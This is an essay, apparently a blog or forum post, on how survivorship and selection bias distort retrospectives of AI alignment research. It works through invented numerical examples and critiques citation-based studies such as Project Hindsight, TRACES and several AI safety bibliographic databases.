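Abandoned work doesn't always disappear. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's internal activity into interpretable parts. The team put the outcome in the title of its post, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

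The team had tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, recognising when a user had harmful intentions. It compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's internal activity. The probe worked very well, even on kinds of prompt that weren't in its training data. Classifiers built from the autoencoders' supposedly meaningful parts did worse, particularly on those new kinds of prompt. The team still thought that sparse autoencoders had some uses, such as exploring what a model has learned, but no longer expected them to transform the field.

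The group that withdrew was prominent and had helped make this work popular. In 2024 the Shallow reviewers listed several of its contributions, including Gemma Scope, a large free collection of sparse autoencoders for other researchers. Despite the withdrawal, Arb Research found 44 outputs on sparse coding for its 2025 edition of the review, more than for any other agenda except a broad category of attacks on current models. It found three for the team's new direction, "pragmatic interpretability".

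The 44 outputs show that a method can stay visible after one leading team leaves it, when many others have the tools, the training and their own reasons to continue. They don't show that the team was wrong. The review covered the year from 30 November 2024, so some of the work came out before the announcement, and many other authors must already have been well into their projects. Papers that criticise the method also count as outputs about it.

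Market making was one researcher's proposal, and few people had built on it. Its Graveyard entry contains only its name and Hubinger's. The record for sparse autoencoders is far clearer because it includes DeepMind's experiments and dozens of papers by people who kept working on them.

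## How missing ideas distort a judgement of what mattered

Little more than the name of market making survives in the record, so it can't affect anyone's estimate of how often alignment ideas succeed or which kinds do best. Estimates that leave out many such ideas can be wrong in several ways, and with real data it is hard to tell how wrong, because nobody knows how good the missing ideas were. With invented numbers, we can decide in advance which ideas are valuable and then compare a retrospective's findings with the truth.

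### An inflated success rate

Suppose researchers begin 100 ideas, of which 20 are valuable. (These numbers are invented, like those in the later examples.) Years later, people still cite or teach half of the valuable ideas and a fifth of the others. These are 10 valuable ideas and 16 others. Anyone who studies only these 26 will find that 38% are valuable, compared with 20% of the original 100. They will also miss the other 10 valuable ideas.

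Readers in this example were reasonably good at picking out valuable ideas, which survived two and a half times as often as the rest. The survivors are therefore better on average than the group they came from, and it is a mistake to expect new ideas to succeed as often as the survivors did. If each idea costs $100,000 to explore, a donor who looked only at the survivors would estimate that a valuable idea costs $260,000. The real cost is $500,000, or $1 million for a valuable idea that also survives.

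More generally, let *v* be the share of all ideas that are valuable, *s* the survival rate of valuable ideas and *t* the survival rate of the others. The share of survivors that are valuable is

*vs* / (*vs* + (1 − *v*)*t*).

This depends on the ratio of *s* to *t*, not on how high either rate is. If every valuable idea survived and 40% of the others did, the survivors would still be 38% valuable. If the rates were 10% and 4%, the figure would again be 38%, but 18 of the 20 valuable ideas would be gone. The survivors' success rate therefore can't show how many good ideas a field has lost.

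In the original example, 10 of the 74 missing ideas are valuable, or about one in seven. A missing idea picked at random would usually not be valuable, even though the missing ideas include half of all the valuable ones.

People don't seem to allow for unreported failures without help. *The Failure Gap* (2026), a post on an investor's blog, describes a study of 2.4 million news articles, along with social media and online reviews. The researchers found that failure was underreported in every domain they examined. In one case, glowing Amazon reviews lowered people's estimates of the painkiller Advil's failure rate from 30% to 7%, when the actual rate was 52%. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a blog's summary and concerns painkillers rather than research ideas, but people underestimated the failure rate even before the reviews influenced them.

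### False lessons about kinds of work

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 ideas are empirical and 50 are conceptual, with 10 valuable ideas in each group. Sixty per cent of the empirical ideas survive but only 10% of the conceptual ones, and within each group valuable ideas are no more likely to survive than the rest. This could happen if papers with experiments get into academic indexes and courses while conceptual forum posts are forgotten.

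The surviving ideas include 30 empirical ones, of which six were valuable, and five conceptual ones, of which one was valuable, so the success rate was one in five for both kinds. A reviewer who lists only the successes will count six empirical ideas and one conceptual idea, and may advise donors to fund experiments.

The result could easily look even worse for conceptual work. Each of its ten valuable ideas has a 90% chance of disappearing, so there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten disappear and a retrospective finds no conceptual successes.

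Comparing success rates instead of counting successes solves the problem in this example, because 20% of the survivors are valuable in both groups. But it works only because valuable ideas were as likely to survive as the others. Suppose experiments expose many bad empirical ideas, so that 60% of valuable empirical ideas survive but only 20% of the others do. Six of the 14 surviving empirical ideas are now valuable, or 43%, compared with 20% of the surviving conceptual ones. The field is better at discarding bad empirical ideas, but it still produces good ideas of both kinds at the same rate. Someone who knew the survival rates could correct for this by reweighting the survivors, but most retrospectives lack those rates.

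Which kind of alignment work looks better may depend on which source a retrospective starts from. Academic indexes and BlueDot's course favour empirical work, but LessWrong's Review ranked *Towards Monosemanticity*, an experimental paper, only 74th.

### Weakened correlations

Selection can also hide a real connection between attention and merit. Let *R* be the correlation between citations and merit among all papers, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Let *S* be the standard deviation of citations among all papers, which measures how widely they are spread, and *s* the standard deviation among the papers that a study includes. If the study chooses papers by their citations, the correlation it finds is

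*r* = *R*(*s*/*S*) / √(1 − *R*² + *R*²(*s*/*S*)²).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the chosen papers have half the usual spread. Then *r* is 0.25 divided by the square root of 0.8125, or about 0.28. Statisticians call this range restriction.

A correlation of 0.5 means that citations account for a quarter of the variation in merit, say 25 units out of 100. Halving the spread of citations cuts those 25 units to 6.25 and leaves the other 75 unchanged. Citations then account for 6.25 units out of 81.25, or about 8%, so the correlation falls to the square root of that share, 0.28.

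If attention scores follow a bell curve, keeping only the top quarter or so of papers halves the spread of scores. Keeping only the top 1%, about the share of 2022 posts that entered "Best of LessWrong", would reduce a correlation of 0.5 between attention and merit to about 0.18. Someone who studied only famous work could then conclude that fame is almost unrelated to merit, even if it is a useful guide across the whole field. A study that compares only the most and least cited papers overstates the correlation instead. If the spread is one and a half times the usual, a correlation of 0.5 rises to about 0.65.

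RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the reverse formula, which estimates the correlation in the full group from the correlation in a restricted one. In LessWrong's first Review, which covered only nominated posts, the correlation between karma and votes was 0.355. If nomination had halved the spread of karma (a hypothetical figure), the correlation among all posts would have been about 0.60.

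That estimate could be far off. *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* (Gross and Fleischman) gives two conditions for the correction. The relationship must be a straight line with equal scatter all along it, and selection must depend only on the measure whose spread has changed. LessWrong members nominated posts for many reasons besides karma, so the Review doesn't meet the second condition.

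### Why merit and fashion can look opposed

Selection can even create a correlation where none existed. In 1946, the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson pointed out that two unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients, because people can be admitted for either one. This is known as Berkson's paradox.

Suppose that of 400 ideas, 100 are good and fashionable, 100 are good but unfashionable, 100 are fashionable but poor, and 100 are neither good nor fashionable. Merit and fashion are uncorrelated, since half the ideas are good whether they are fashionable or not. If readers overlook only the 100 that are neither, then all of the unfashionable ideas they notice are good, compared with half of the fashionable ones. Among the ideas they notice, the correlation between merit and fashion is −0.5, and a reader might conclude that fashion attracts shallow work.

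The paradox depends on how merit and fashion combine to attract attention. Suppose instead that readers notice 10% of ideas with neither quality, 30% of those with one and 90% of those with both, so that each quality triples an idea's chances. They then notice 90 ideas that are both good and fashionable, 30 that are only good, 30 that are only fashionable, and 10 that are neither. Three-quarters of the fashionable ideas they notice are good, and so are three-quarters of the unfashionable ones. Both groups look better than they are, but fashionable ideas look no worse than unfashionable ones.

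Complaints that research follows fashion are common in alignment. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* compares the focus on interpretability to "searching under the light", because such work is legible and lets people show that they have done something real. This could well be right, and the argument is about incentives, so it doesn't rely on a correlation between popularity and merit. But a reader who reaches the same view by comparing popular papers with obscure ones they happen to admire should be more careful, because an obscure paper usually needs some special merit to come to their notice.

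Selection of this kind may help to explain an odd survey result. In *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications*, Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen (2016) showed 1,819 researchers pairs of papers and asked which had influenced their own research more. The researchers saw each paper's title, authors, journal and year, but not its citation count. When both papers were among the ten most cited that a researcher had cited, the researchers chose the more cited one only 51% of the time, and not much more often when the two were more than a thousand citations apart.

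Those gaps are too large for a narrow range of citations to explain fully. Radicchi and colleagues suggest that people sometimes cite a famous paper out of conformity or as homage. If so, researchers cite some papers because they are useful and others because they are famous, and Berkson's paradox would weaken the link between fame and usefulness among the papers they cite.

### Why risky strategies look better among survivors

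An idea's survival can also depend on how well a project turned out, which makes risky strategies look better than they are. Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, analysed this in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by observing other companies, but they can observe only the survivors, and business books concentrate on the most successful of those. Denrell showed that a risky practice can look beneficial in this sample even if it makes no difference to average performance among all companies.

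Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 research teams make bold bets and 100 work cautiously. Half the bold teams score +10 and half score −10, while every cautious team scores 0, so both strategies average 0. If the teams that score −10 close down and nobody writes about them, the surviving bold teams average +10 and the cautious ones still average 0. Boldness would look just as good if the failed teams had scored −30, even though all the bold teams together would then have averaged −10.

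Krakovsky (2004) describes how the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders persisted after early failures and persuaded sceptics to support them. Denrell thought these traits were also necessary "in order to fail spectacularly", since a persistent and persuasive founder with a bad idea can waste a lot of other people's money. He found the same problem with practices that concentrate resources. Many successful companies focus on one product, but so do many that fail.

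Advice drawn from famous successes can have this weakness. In the discussion of Richard Ngo's retrospective *What just happened*, one commenter doubted that intelligence is simple enough for theories like those of physics. A reply pointed to Newton, Darwin and Turing, whose elegant theories would have seemed implausible before anyone had found them, though it added that betting on simplicity hasn't worked in every field. These examples are good reasons to think that such a theory is possible, but a list of successes is little evidence of how often the search succeeds. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether. His theory was elegant and attracted able mathematicians, but it was wrong. Few people now mention it when they discuss research strategy.

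The criticism applies less to Ethan Perez's *Tips for empirical alignment research* (2024). Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, lists traits that his strong collaborators tend to share, such as being able to test a simple idea within a day. His weaker collaborators may have been just as fast, but Perez has supervised many junior researchers, so he has probably seen failures that his readers haven't. Speed also plausibly helps because a quick test lets researchers abandon a bad idea sooner. Perez limits the advice to experiments on language models, outside interpretability, and says that researchers can succeed in different ways.

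Knowing about the failures may not be enough, because people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it ended. Denrell told Krakovsky that we call a decision visionary if it works and reckless if it doesn't. Rosenzweig's *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (2007) gives the example of Dell, which *Fortune* ranked as the world's most admired company in 2005. Two years later, when Dell's results had slumped, *Business Week* said it had "succumbed to complacency". Dell may have become complacent in the meantime, but the poor results probably influenced the diagnosis. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind team explains that it has moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of neural networks. A historian could be similarly tempted to call the earlier ambition naive.

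Looking only at the most-cited papers can make the distortion worse. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that as selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even if skilled people take the same risks as others. Suppose there are 1,000 papers, of which 200 are good. Good papers normally get 20 citations and the rest get five, but one paper in every hundred, good or bad, becomes famous by luck and gets 1,000. Of the 208 papers with more than ten citations, 96% are good. Of the ten with more than 500, only two are. Real citation counts are less extreme, and merit probably helps papers become famous. Still, luck may distort a retrospective of a field's ten best-known papers more than one of its top two hundred.

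### Judges who already know which papers are famous

One way to check whether citations measure merit is to ask experts to rate papers and see whether highly cited papers get better ratings. This is circular if the experts know which papers are highly cited and let that influence their ratings.

Suppose merit and citation counts are uncorrelated, but experts give a paper's citation count half as much weight as its merit. With both on the same scale, the correlation between their ratings and the citation counts will be 0.5 / √(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.45. A researcher could present this as good evidence that citations track merit, although the correlation comes entirely from the experts' knowledge of the citations.

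Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, tested this influence by asking 9,380 researchers to rate papers they had cited. A randomly chosen 15% first saw each paper's citation count and its rank among papers from the same field and year. Citations and ratings were related in both groups, but much more strongly among those who saw the counts.

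The change came mainly from papers in the less cited half. Showing the counts lowered these papers' ratings for overall quality, significance, novelty and how widely their findings applied, but had no substantial effect on the more cited half. It had no statistically clear effect on ratings of validity, perhaps because researchers feel more confident judging validity for themselves.

Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated the effects at a modest 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations. The effects may be larger elsewhere, because these researchers had already cited the papers and many probably knew roughly how famous they were. Both groups also saw the journal and the authors' names. *Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the study, notes that researchers who didn't see the counts perceived no large differences in quality. Those small differences are better evidence that citations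 track merit, although they too may partly reflect reputation.

Hiding citation counts doesn't help much if the judges already know them. When Radicchi and colleagues asked researchers to choose between two of their own papers, the researchers preferred the more cited one 61% of the time, and almost 75% of the time when the counts differed by at least 50. Radicchi and colleagues take this as evidence that citations match expert opinion when the experts know the work well. But researchers often know which of their own papers are well cited, and may have come to see those as the important ones.

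Alignment is a small field, and its experts are likely to recognise a well-known post even without its karma score. Many of them also learned the subject from the same courses and lists. The choice of experts can introduce a further bias, because people who left the field are harder to find. For the interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer looked for diverse, senior people in the field who were easy to reach. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available, which the interviewer acknowledges as a particular problem. A retrospective that relied on such a panel would judge MIRI's work without hearing from anyone who could explain it.

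### When the missing ideas matter little

A very small number of missing ideas can't distort an estimate much. Suppose again that 20 of 100 ideas are valuable, but that 95 ideas survive. If all five missing ideas were valuable, the success rate among the survivors would be 16%, and if none of them were, it would be 21%. Both are close to the true 20%. But if only 26 ideas survived, 10 of them valuable, someone who saw only the survivors couldn't rule out any true rate from 10% to 84%, because any number of the 74 missing ideas could be valuable.

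A low survival rate is less harmful if survival is unrelated to what the retrospective is meant to measure. If 26 of the 100 ideas survived by chance, they would usually include three to seven valuable ones. An estimate based on them would be imprecise, but equally likely to be too high or too low.

A retrospective based on surviving ideas can give the right overall success rate and still give a misleading picture of which kind of work succeeded. When 60% of the empirical ideas and 10% of the conceptual ones survived regardless of value, seven of the 35 survivors were valuable, which matches the true rate of 20%. But the retrospective would show six times as many successes for empirical work as for conceptual work.

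## Retrospectives built on citations, in science policy and in AI safety

In the 1960s and 1970s, three American studies estimated how much basic research contributes to useful technology. (Basic research aims to understand something, without necessarily having an application in view.) Each study took a set of successes and traced them back to the research behind them. The estimates ranged from almost nothing to about 70%, and much of the difference came from the choice of successes and how far back each study looked.

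### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department wanted to know what it had gained from the roughly $10 billion it had spent on research between 1945 and 1963. Its teams chose 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a cargo aircraft. They compared each with an older system built for a similar purpose, looked for technology that the older one hadn't used, and traced it back to "events", each of which began with a new idea and ended when somebody had tested it. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covers 710 events. The project's director, Colonel Raymond Isenson, estimated that a fuller search might have found two to three times as many.

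Sherwin and Isenson reported that a recognised defence need motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3%, about two of the 710, came from undirected science, meaning research that aimed only to extend knowledge.

Comparing new systems with ones in use 10 to 20 years earlier made a low figure likely, because any technology the older systems already contained couldn't count. Sherwin and Isenson noted in *Project Hindsight* (1967) that only 10% of the innovations behind the improvements existed when engineers designed the older systems. A guided missile depends on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but its predecessor did too, so the study couldn't count those discoveries as events.

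Isenson acknowledged that the study couldn't support any conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research. Sherwin and Isenson suggested that such research reaches engineers mainly through textbooks, handbooks and university courses. Tracing individual events captures little of that influence.

The study had no control group of unused research. Isenson explained that failures are very hard to define, and his best example was Navaho, a missile that never entered service. Work on it contributed to the navigation systems, onboard computers and liquid-fuel rocket engines of later programmes, so a study of cancelled weapons would have wrongly counted that research as a failure. This is a good reason not to judge research by the fate of the project that paid for it, but there is still a need to look at research that nobody used.

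For example, Isenson concluded that research on technology needs continuing contact between researchers and the engineers who apply their results. He found support for this in more than 93% of the events in that category. He acknowledged that more isolated researchers might have solved the same problems but failed to "sell" their solutions. If most unused projects also had close contact with engineers, contact wouldn't explain why others were used.

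Isenson also noticed that several important scientific contributions came from people whose peers doubted their approach. In each case he sampled, the researcher had left the group and found new funding, and Isenson recommended keeping several funding sources for every field. That may be good advice, but researchers who broke away and turned out to be wrong are probably missing from the study, just as failed founders are missing in Denrell's example.

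Hindsight did have a useful baseline for one question. The Defense Department directly financed about 85% of the events, while accounting for about 59% of the combined research spending of the department, industry and other parts of the economy. But a study that starts with weapons favours military research. If the teams had started with 20 medical devices, the same defence spending might have looked wasteful.

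The method was fairly repeatable. Two teams independently studied the Mark 46 torpedo, and although one investigated almost 40% more events, its list included about 90% of the other team's. The teams also found nearly the same shares of events by funder and type of organisation. This suggests that the investigators' personal judgement wasn't a serious problem, but it can't show whether the torpedo was a good place to start.

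Missing records may have been a larger problem. The team studying Minuteman II found that companies readily supplied evidence of their contributions, while government laboratories had often changed staff and had less time, fewer records and less reason to help. Isenson reported that the investigators' familiarity with the government laboratories partly made up for this gap in evidence.

### TRACES and the opposite answer

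The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, sponsored a study that reached a very different conclusion. In *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, the IIT Research Institute examined the origins of five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the videotape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas). About 70% of the key events behind them were "non-mission" research, which scientists had done without the eventual application in mind.

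Non-mission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight mostly didn't look back that far, while TRACES went back about half a century. The two studies also started from different kinds of innovation. Two of the five in TRACES are tools that scientists use in their own research and, as one would expect, scientists had done much of the work behind them.

Each study favoured the kind of research its sponsor mainly funded. An agency's interests can affect which successes seem worth explaining, even if nobody cheats.

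The two results are compatible, because they describe different technologies over different periods. Neither shows which kind of research is the better investment. Suppose 70% of the events behind a set of innovations came from basic research. If 70% of all projects at the time were also basic, the two kinds of project were equally productive. If 90% were basic, applied projects were almost four times as productive as basic ones. Finding out which was the case requires counting all the projects, including those that contributed to no innovation.

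### Comroe and Dripps, and an attempt to repeat them

The physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied the approach to medicine. They asked specialists to choose the most important advances in treating the heart and lungs, then identified the key articles that had made those advances possible. They published the study in *Science* in 1976 and gave the full account in *The top ten clinical advances in cardiovascular-pulmonary medicine and surgery 1945-1975* (Comroe and Dripps, 1977).

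Comroe and Dripps found that 41% of the key articles weren't clinically oriented when their authors did the research, and that 62% reported basic research. The second figure is higher because they called research basic if the researchers were trying to explain a mechanism, even if they were studying patients. So at least 21% of the articles were both basic and clinically oriented.

A list of the ten best advances excludes treatments that seemed promising and failed, so Comroe and Dripps's figures don't cover the research behind those treatments. In the 1950s, for instance, some surgeons treated angina by tying off arteries in the chest, until trials showed that a sham operation worked just as well.

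People nevertheless often cited Comroe and Dripps's study to argue for larger budgets for basic research. In Britain, the research councils' annual spending on basic research rose from £444 million to £769 million during the 1990s, although it would be hard to attribute the rise directly to the study. Partly for this reason, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) re-examined the study in *From Bedside to Bench*.

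Grant and colleagues tried to apply the original study's method to intensive care for newborn babies and concluded that the study, as reported, was not "repeatable, reliable or valid". They then developed a method based on bibliographic databases. They used a Delphi survey, which questions experts in several rounds, to identify five of the most important advances in newborn care, and analysed the papers underpinning them. Looking back about 17 years, they found that between 2% and 21% of this research was basic.

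The new figures don't refute the 62%, because newborn care is a different field and the two studies defined basic research differently. Grant and colleagues classified papers by the journal they appeared in, so a study of mechanisms in a clinical journal could count as clinical. They warned against reading too much into their results. *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, quotes an email in which Grant called classifying papers by journal "too crude", though he knew of no other way to do it bibliometrically.

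The repeat study shows that the headline number depends heavily on method. Better classification would give a more reliable account of what led to the five advances, but Grant and colleagues, like Comroe and Dripps, looked only at successes.

### A database built from organisations' own lists

Compilers of AI safety datasets usually start with organisations, keywords or citations instead of a list of successes, but these choices can still leave out important work. Riedel and Deibel's TAI Safety Bibliographic Database aimed for nearly complete coverage of the formal research that 17 safety-focused organisations produced between 2016 and 2020. They asked the organisations for lists of papers, searched the references of existing reviews, and collected about 360 items. They then compared the organisations by number of papers and citations.

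A commenter noticed that the database included *AugMix*, a 2019 paper on making image classifiers more reliable, whose first author was Dan Hendrycks, but left out another 2019 paper by Hendrycks, on how common image corruptions affect classifiers. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the year's list by a wide margin. The commenter's explanation was that only *AugMix* had co-authors at DeepMind.

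One of the database's makers replied that it was biased towards safety organisations but not towards large ones, because small organisations were more likely to answer emails. But the database could still miss a doctoral student working outside these organisations.

The commenter gave a second example from verification, in which researchers try to prove that a neural network will behave correctly for every input in a range. The database included DeepMind papers on the subject but omitted an influential paper by Eric Wong that some of them followed up. Someone using the database to find the origins of this work could have credited the wrong people.

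These omissions were partly deliberate, because the database excluded papers that researchers would probably have written anyway. The commenter objected that this rule can penalise success. If a few researchers at MIRI had worked on verification and nobody had followed them, their papers would probably have qualified. Instead, early papers by Wong and others attracted many researchers, and the subject came to look like ordinary machine learning. The rule could therefore exclude an idea because it spread, which is the reverse of most survivorship bias.

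The maker accepted that the rule was hard to apply consistently and preferred to exclude all such borderline work. As a non-specialist working on a side project, the maker couldn't judge which papers were notable. Citation counts wouldn't have solved the problem, because they don't show whether the citations come from safety researchers.

The ranking is reasonable evidence of how much attention the 17 organisations' listed papers received, but much weaker evidence of which organisation deserved a donation. Because of MIRI's secrecy, its only entries for 2020 besides some blog posts were papers it had first released years earlier. BERI supported researchers without requiring them to acknowledge it. A low citation count could therefore reflect secrecy or missing credit as well as a lack of interest.

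### Companies, universities and a missing paper

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided each paper's citations among its authors' institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities.

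This is good evidence about those eleven institutions, but Strauss and colleagues chose them for their significant contributions to research. The comparison doesn't cover nonprofits, independent researchers or other universities unless they shared a paper with one of the eleven. Coverage also favored the companies, because Strauss and colleagues added research and blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, while the universities' papers came from OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work.

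Even so, the dataset appears to be missing one of OpenAI's most famous papers, Ouyang et al. (2022), which described how to train language models to follow instructions using human feedback, in work that led to ChatGPT. The paper had about 13,000 citations, and all its authors were at OpenAI. The dataset lists 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, so adding this paper would raise the total to about 30,700.

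The correction would strengthen the conclusion that companies dominate citations. It also shows how much an organisation's total can depend on a single paper. Strauss and colleagues could notice the omission because the paper is so well known, but few people would notice a missing paper with three citations.

Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Companies might do better research, but they also have famous names and products that other researchers want to study. Selective publication could also widen the gap, because a company that releases only its most interesting results will have a higher average than a university that publishes nearly everything, even if their research is equally good. Strauss and colleagues say Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. Comparing the quality of all company and university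 research would require access to the studies they kept private.

Strauss and colleagues also argue that researchers neglect the risks of AI systems already in use. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, persuasion and misinformation. These figures count papers, so a study didn't need to be popular to be included, but it did need to use one of the chosen keywords in its title or abstract. Companies may also study some of these risks privately, so the figures are better evidence of what outsiders can read than of what companies know.

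### Counting papers without citations

A dataset published on LessWrong in 2026 counts AI safety papers rather than citations. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety. These made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026.

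This count gives every accepted conference paper the same weight, whether it is uncited or famous. But the conferences accept only 20–30% of submissions, and much safety research appears as preprints or forum posts. The dataset has only 27 papers on agent foundations and nine on AI control, although LessWrong members voted a control paper the best post of 2023.

In the count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list, but only 150 of the 954 from 2026 (16%) did. The compilers may have missed about a tenth of the links, and their definition of safety differs from Riedel and Deibel's. Still, a database built by asking known organisations for their 2026 papers would probably miss most of that year's safety research at these conferences.

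The organisations' ranking depends on how the compilers assign credit. The table compares the conference count with Strauss and colleagues' data on generative AI as a whole. MATS is a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, and Mila is an AI institute in Montreal.

| Dataset | Ranked by | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Papers | Google DeepMind (969) | Carnegie Mellon (878) | Stanford (828) |
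| Strauss and colleagues | Total citations | Google DeepMind (69,453) | Stanford (19,701) | OpenAI (17,709) |
| Strauss and colleagues | Citations per paper | OpenAI (278) | Meta (196) | Anthropic (131) |
| Conference count | Safety papers led | MATS (48) | Mila (46) | Google DeepMind (42) |
| Conference count | Safety papers with any affiliation | Google DeepMind (107) | OpenAI (74) | Anthropic (51) |

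In the conference count, companies rank much higher if a single co-author is enough for credit, because their staff often mentor or join projects that other people lead. The ranking by leadership is also stricter for companies, because it counts some papers that Mila's members only co-authored or mentored but doesn't count such papers for Anthropic or DeepMind. Both rankings are useful for describing who takes part in published research, but they don't show what would have happened without a particular organisation, and they omit unacknowledged help.

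### Drawing the borders of the field

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has used citations to find the field's boundaries. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) started with a map that groups scientific papers by the citations between them, then looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which an AI system learns what its goal should be.

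Toner and Acharya first found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% used their keywords. They then read 20 to 30 recent titles from each cluster, including the ten most cited and the ten with the most citation links to the rest of the cluster. This left 13 clusters. Finally, they checked random samples from these and kept the eight in which at least 40% of the sampled papers seemed relevant. The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

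An uncited paper could be included if it belonged to one of these clusters. But a small group of safety papers inside a larger cluster could easily be lost, because Toner and Acharya would probably have discarded the whole cluster at the second step if its most-cited papers were about something else. Their keywords included "corrigibility" and "AI alignment", but none of the eight clusters was mainly about either subject.

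The influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fell outside the eight clusters. It aimed to turn philosophical worries about AI into technical problems researchers could work on. The map placed it with books and papers about the future of AI, where the most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Toner and Acharya recognised that this cluster was relevant and described it in an appendix, but anyone who read only the main results would miss it.

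Toner and Acharya called the most-cited papers in each area "foundational". In reward learning, these were a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations and two papers, from 2000 and 2004, on inferring a goal from observed behaviour. Toner and Acharya acknowledged that much of this research had other motives, such as making robots more responsive to their users. They also warned that reward-learning papers using deep reinforcement learning might belong to a more general cluster. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences is one example.

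The clusters also change as new papers cite old ones. By the time Toner and Acharya published their results, a major update to the map had changed the original clusters. So whether a 2018 paper counts as safety research can depend on who cited it years later.

The map does show where published work and citations were concentrated. The largest robustness cluster by far, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make an AI system fail. Toner and Acharya suggest that the topic's prestige may have led researchers to neglect related problems. Testing this would require a list of related problems that people proposed and then dropped.

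The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) developed its definition of safety research with CSET's staff, who labelled a sample of articles. ETO trained a classifier to find similar articles in a much larger collection. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. These averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

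This is evidence that safety research, broadly defined, gets more attention than most AI research. ETO's definition includes subjects such as bias and explainability, so we can infer little from the average about theoretical work on alignment. American organisations had authors on 30% of all the safety articles but 44% of the most-cited tenth, while the share with European authors was nearly the same in both groups. The higher American share among the most-cited articles could reflect better work, greater fame or both.

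ETO's definition normally excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or define questions for future research are less likely to qualify. The definition is sensible for measuring how much research people are doing on particular safety problems, but less suitable for finding out which ideas shaped the field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is largely an agenda, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude it but include many later papers on the questions it raised.

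## How much citations and survival still say about quality

The gaps in these datasets would matter little if nearly all the missing work were poor. People who rely on citations have good reasons to think most of it is, and studies of peer review and replication give some idea of to what extent they are right.

### The case for trusting attention

A researcher who builds on a method may spend a year on it, so they have a strong reason to find out whether it works and to drop it if it doesn't. They often learn things that are never published, such as that the code fails on larger models or that two students couldn't reproduce the main result. When such researchers drop an idea, this unpublished knowledge affects what the field chooses to work on. Someone who judges the idea years later from the papers alone may know less than they did.

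Citing a paper takes less effort than building on it, but authors still have reasons to be selective. Their space is limited, their reviewers may know the literature, and relying on a bad result can embarrass them. A paper with 300 citations has therefore passed many small checks by people who know the subject. Nobody can read everything, so even if these checks are unreliable, using citations to decide what to read may still be much better than choosing at random.

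*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* disputes the idea that a citation is a judgement of quality, arguing that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work and cite only a small fraction of the relevant sources. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, also thought that citations reflect a paper's usefulness more than its quality. Usefulness and quality overlap, since an author gains little by citing a paper that readers know is wrong, but this protects a field only from well-known errors.

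### Universities and single papers

Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, compared citations with expert ratings from the UK's 2014 national research assessment. Expert panels rated about 191,000 publications submitted by universities and gave roughly 30% of them the top mark of four stars. Traag and Waltman compared the share of each university's publications in a field that received four stars with the share that were among the most cited 10% for their field and year.

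The correlation between the two shares was above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, physics, chemistry and public health, but only 0.39 in mathematics. If citations had replaced the panels in physics, the four-star share would have changed by less than about three percentage points at half of the universities.

*The Metric Tide*, an official report on the same assessment, had found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4, but it compared citations and ratings for single publications. If both measures follow bell curves and their correlation is *r*, the more cited of two random papers also has the higher rating with probability

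1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

This is about 60% when *r* is 0.3 and about 80% when *r* is 0.8, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

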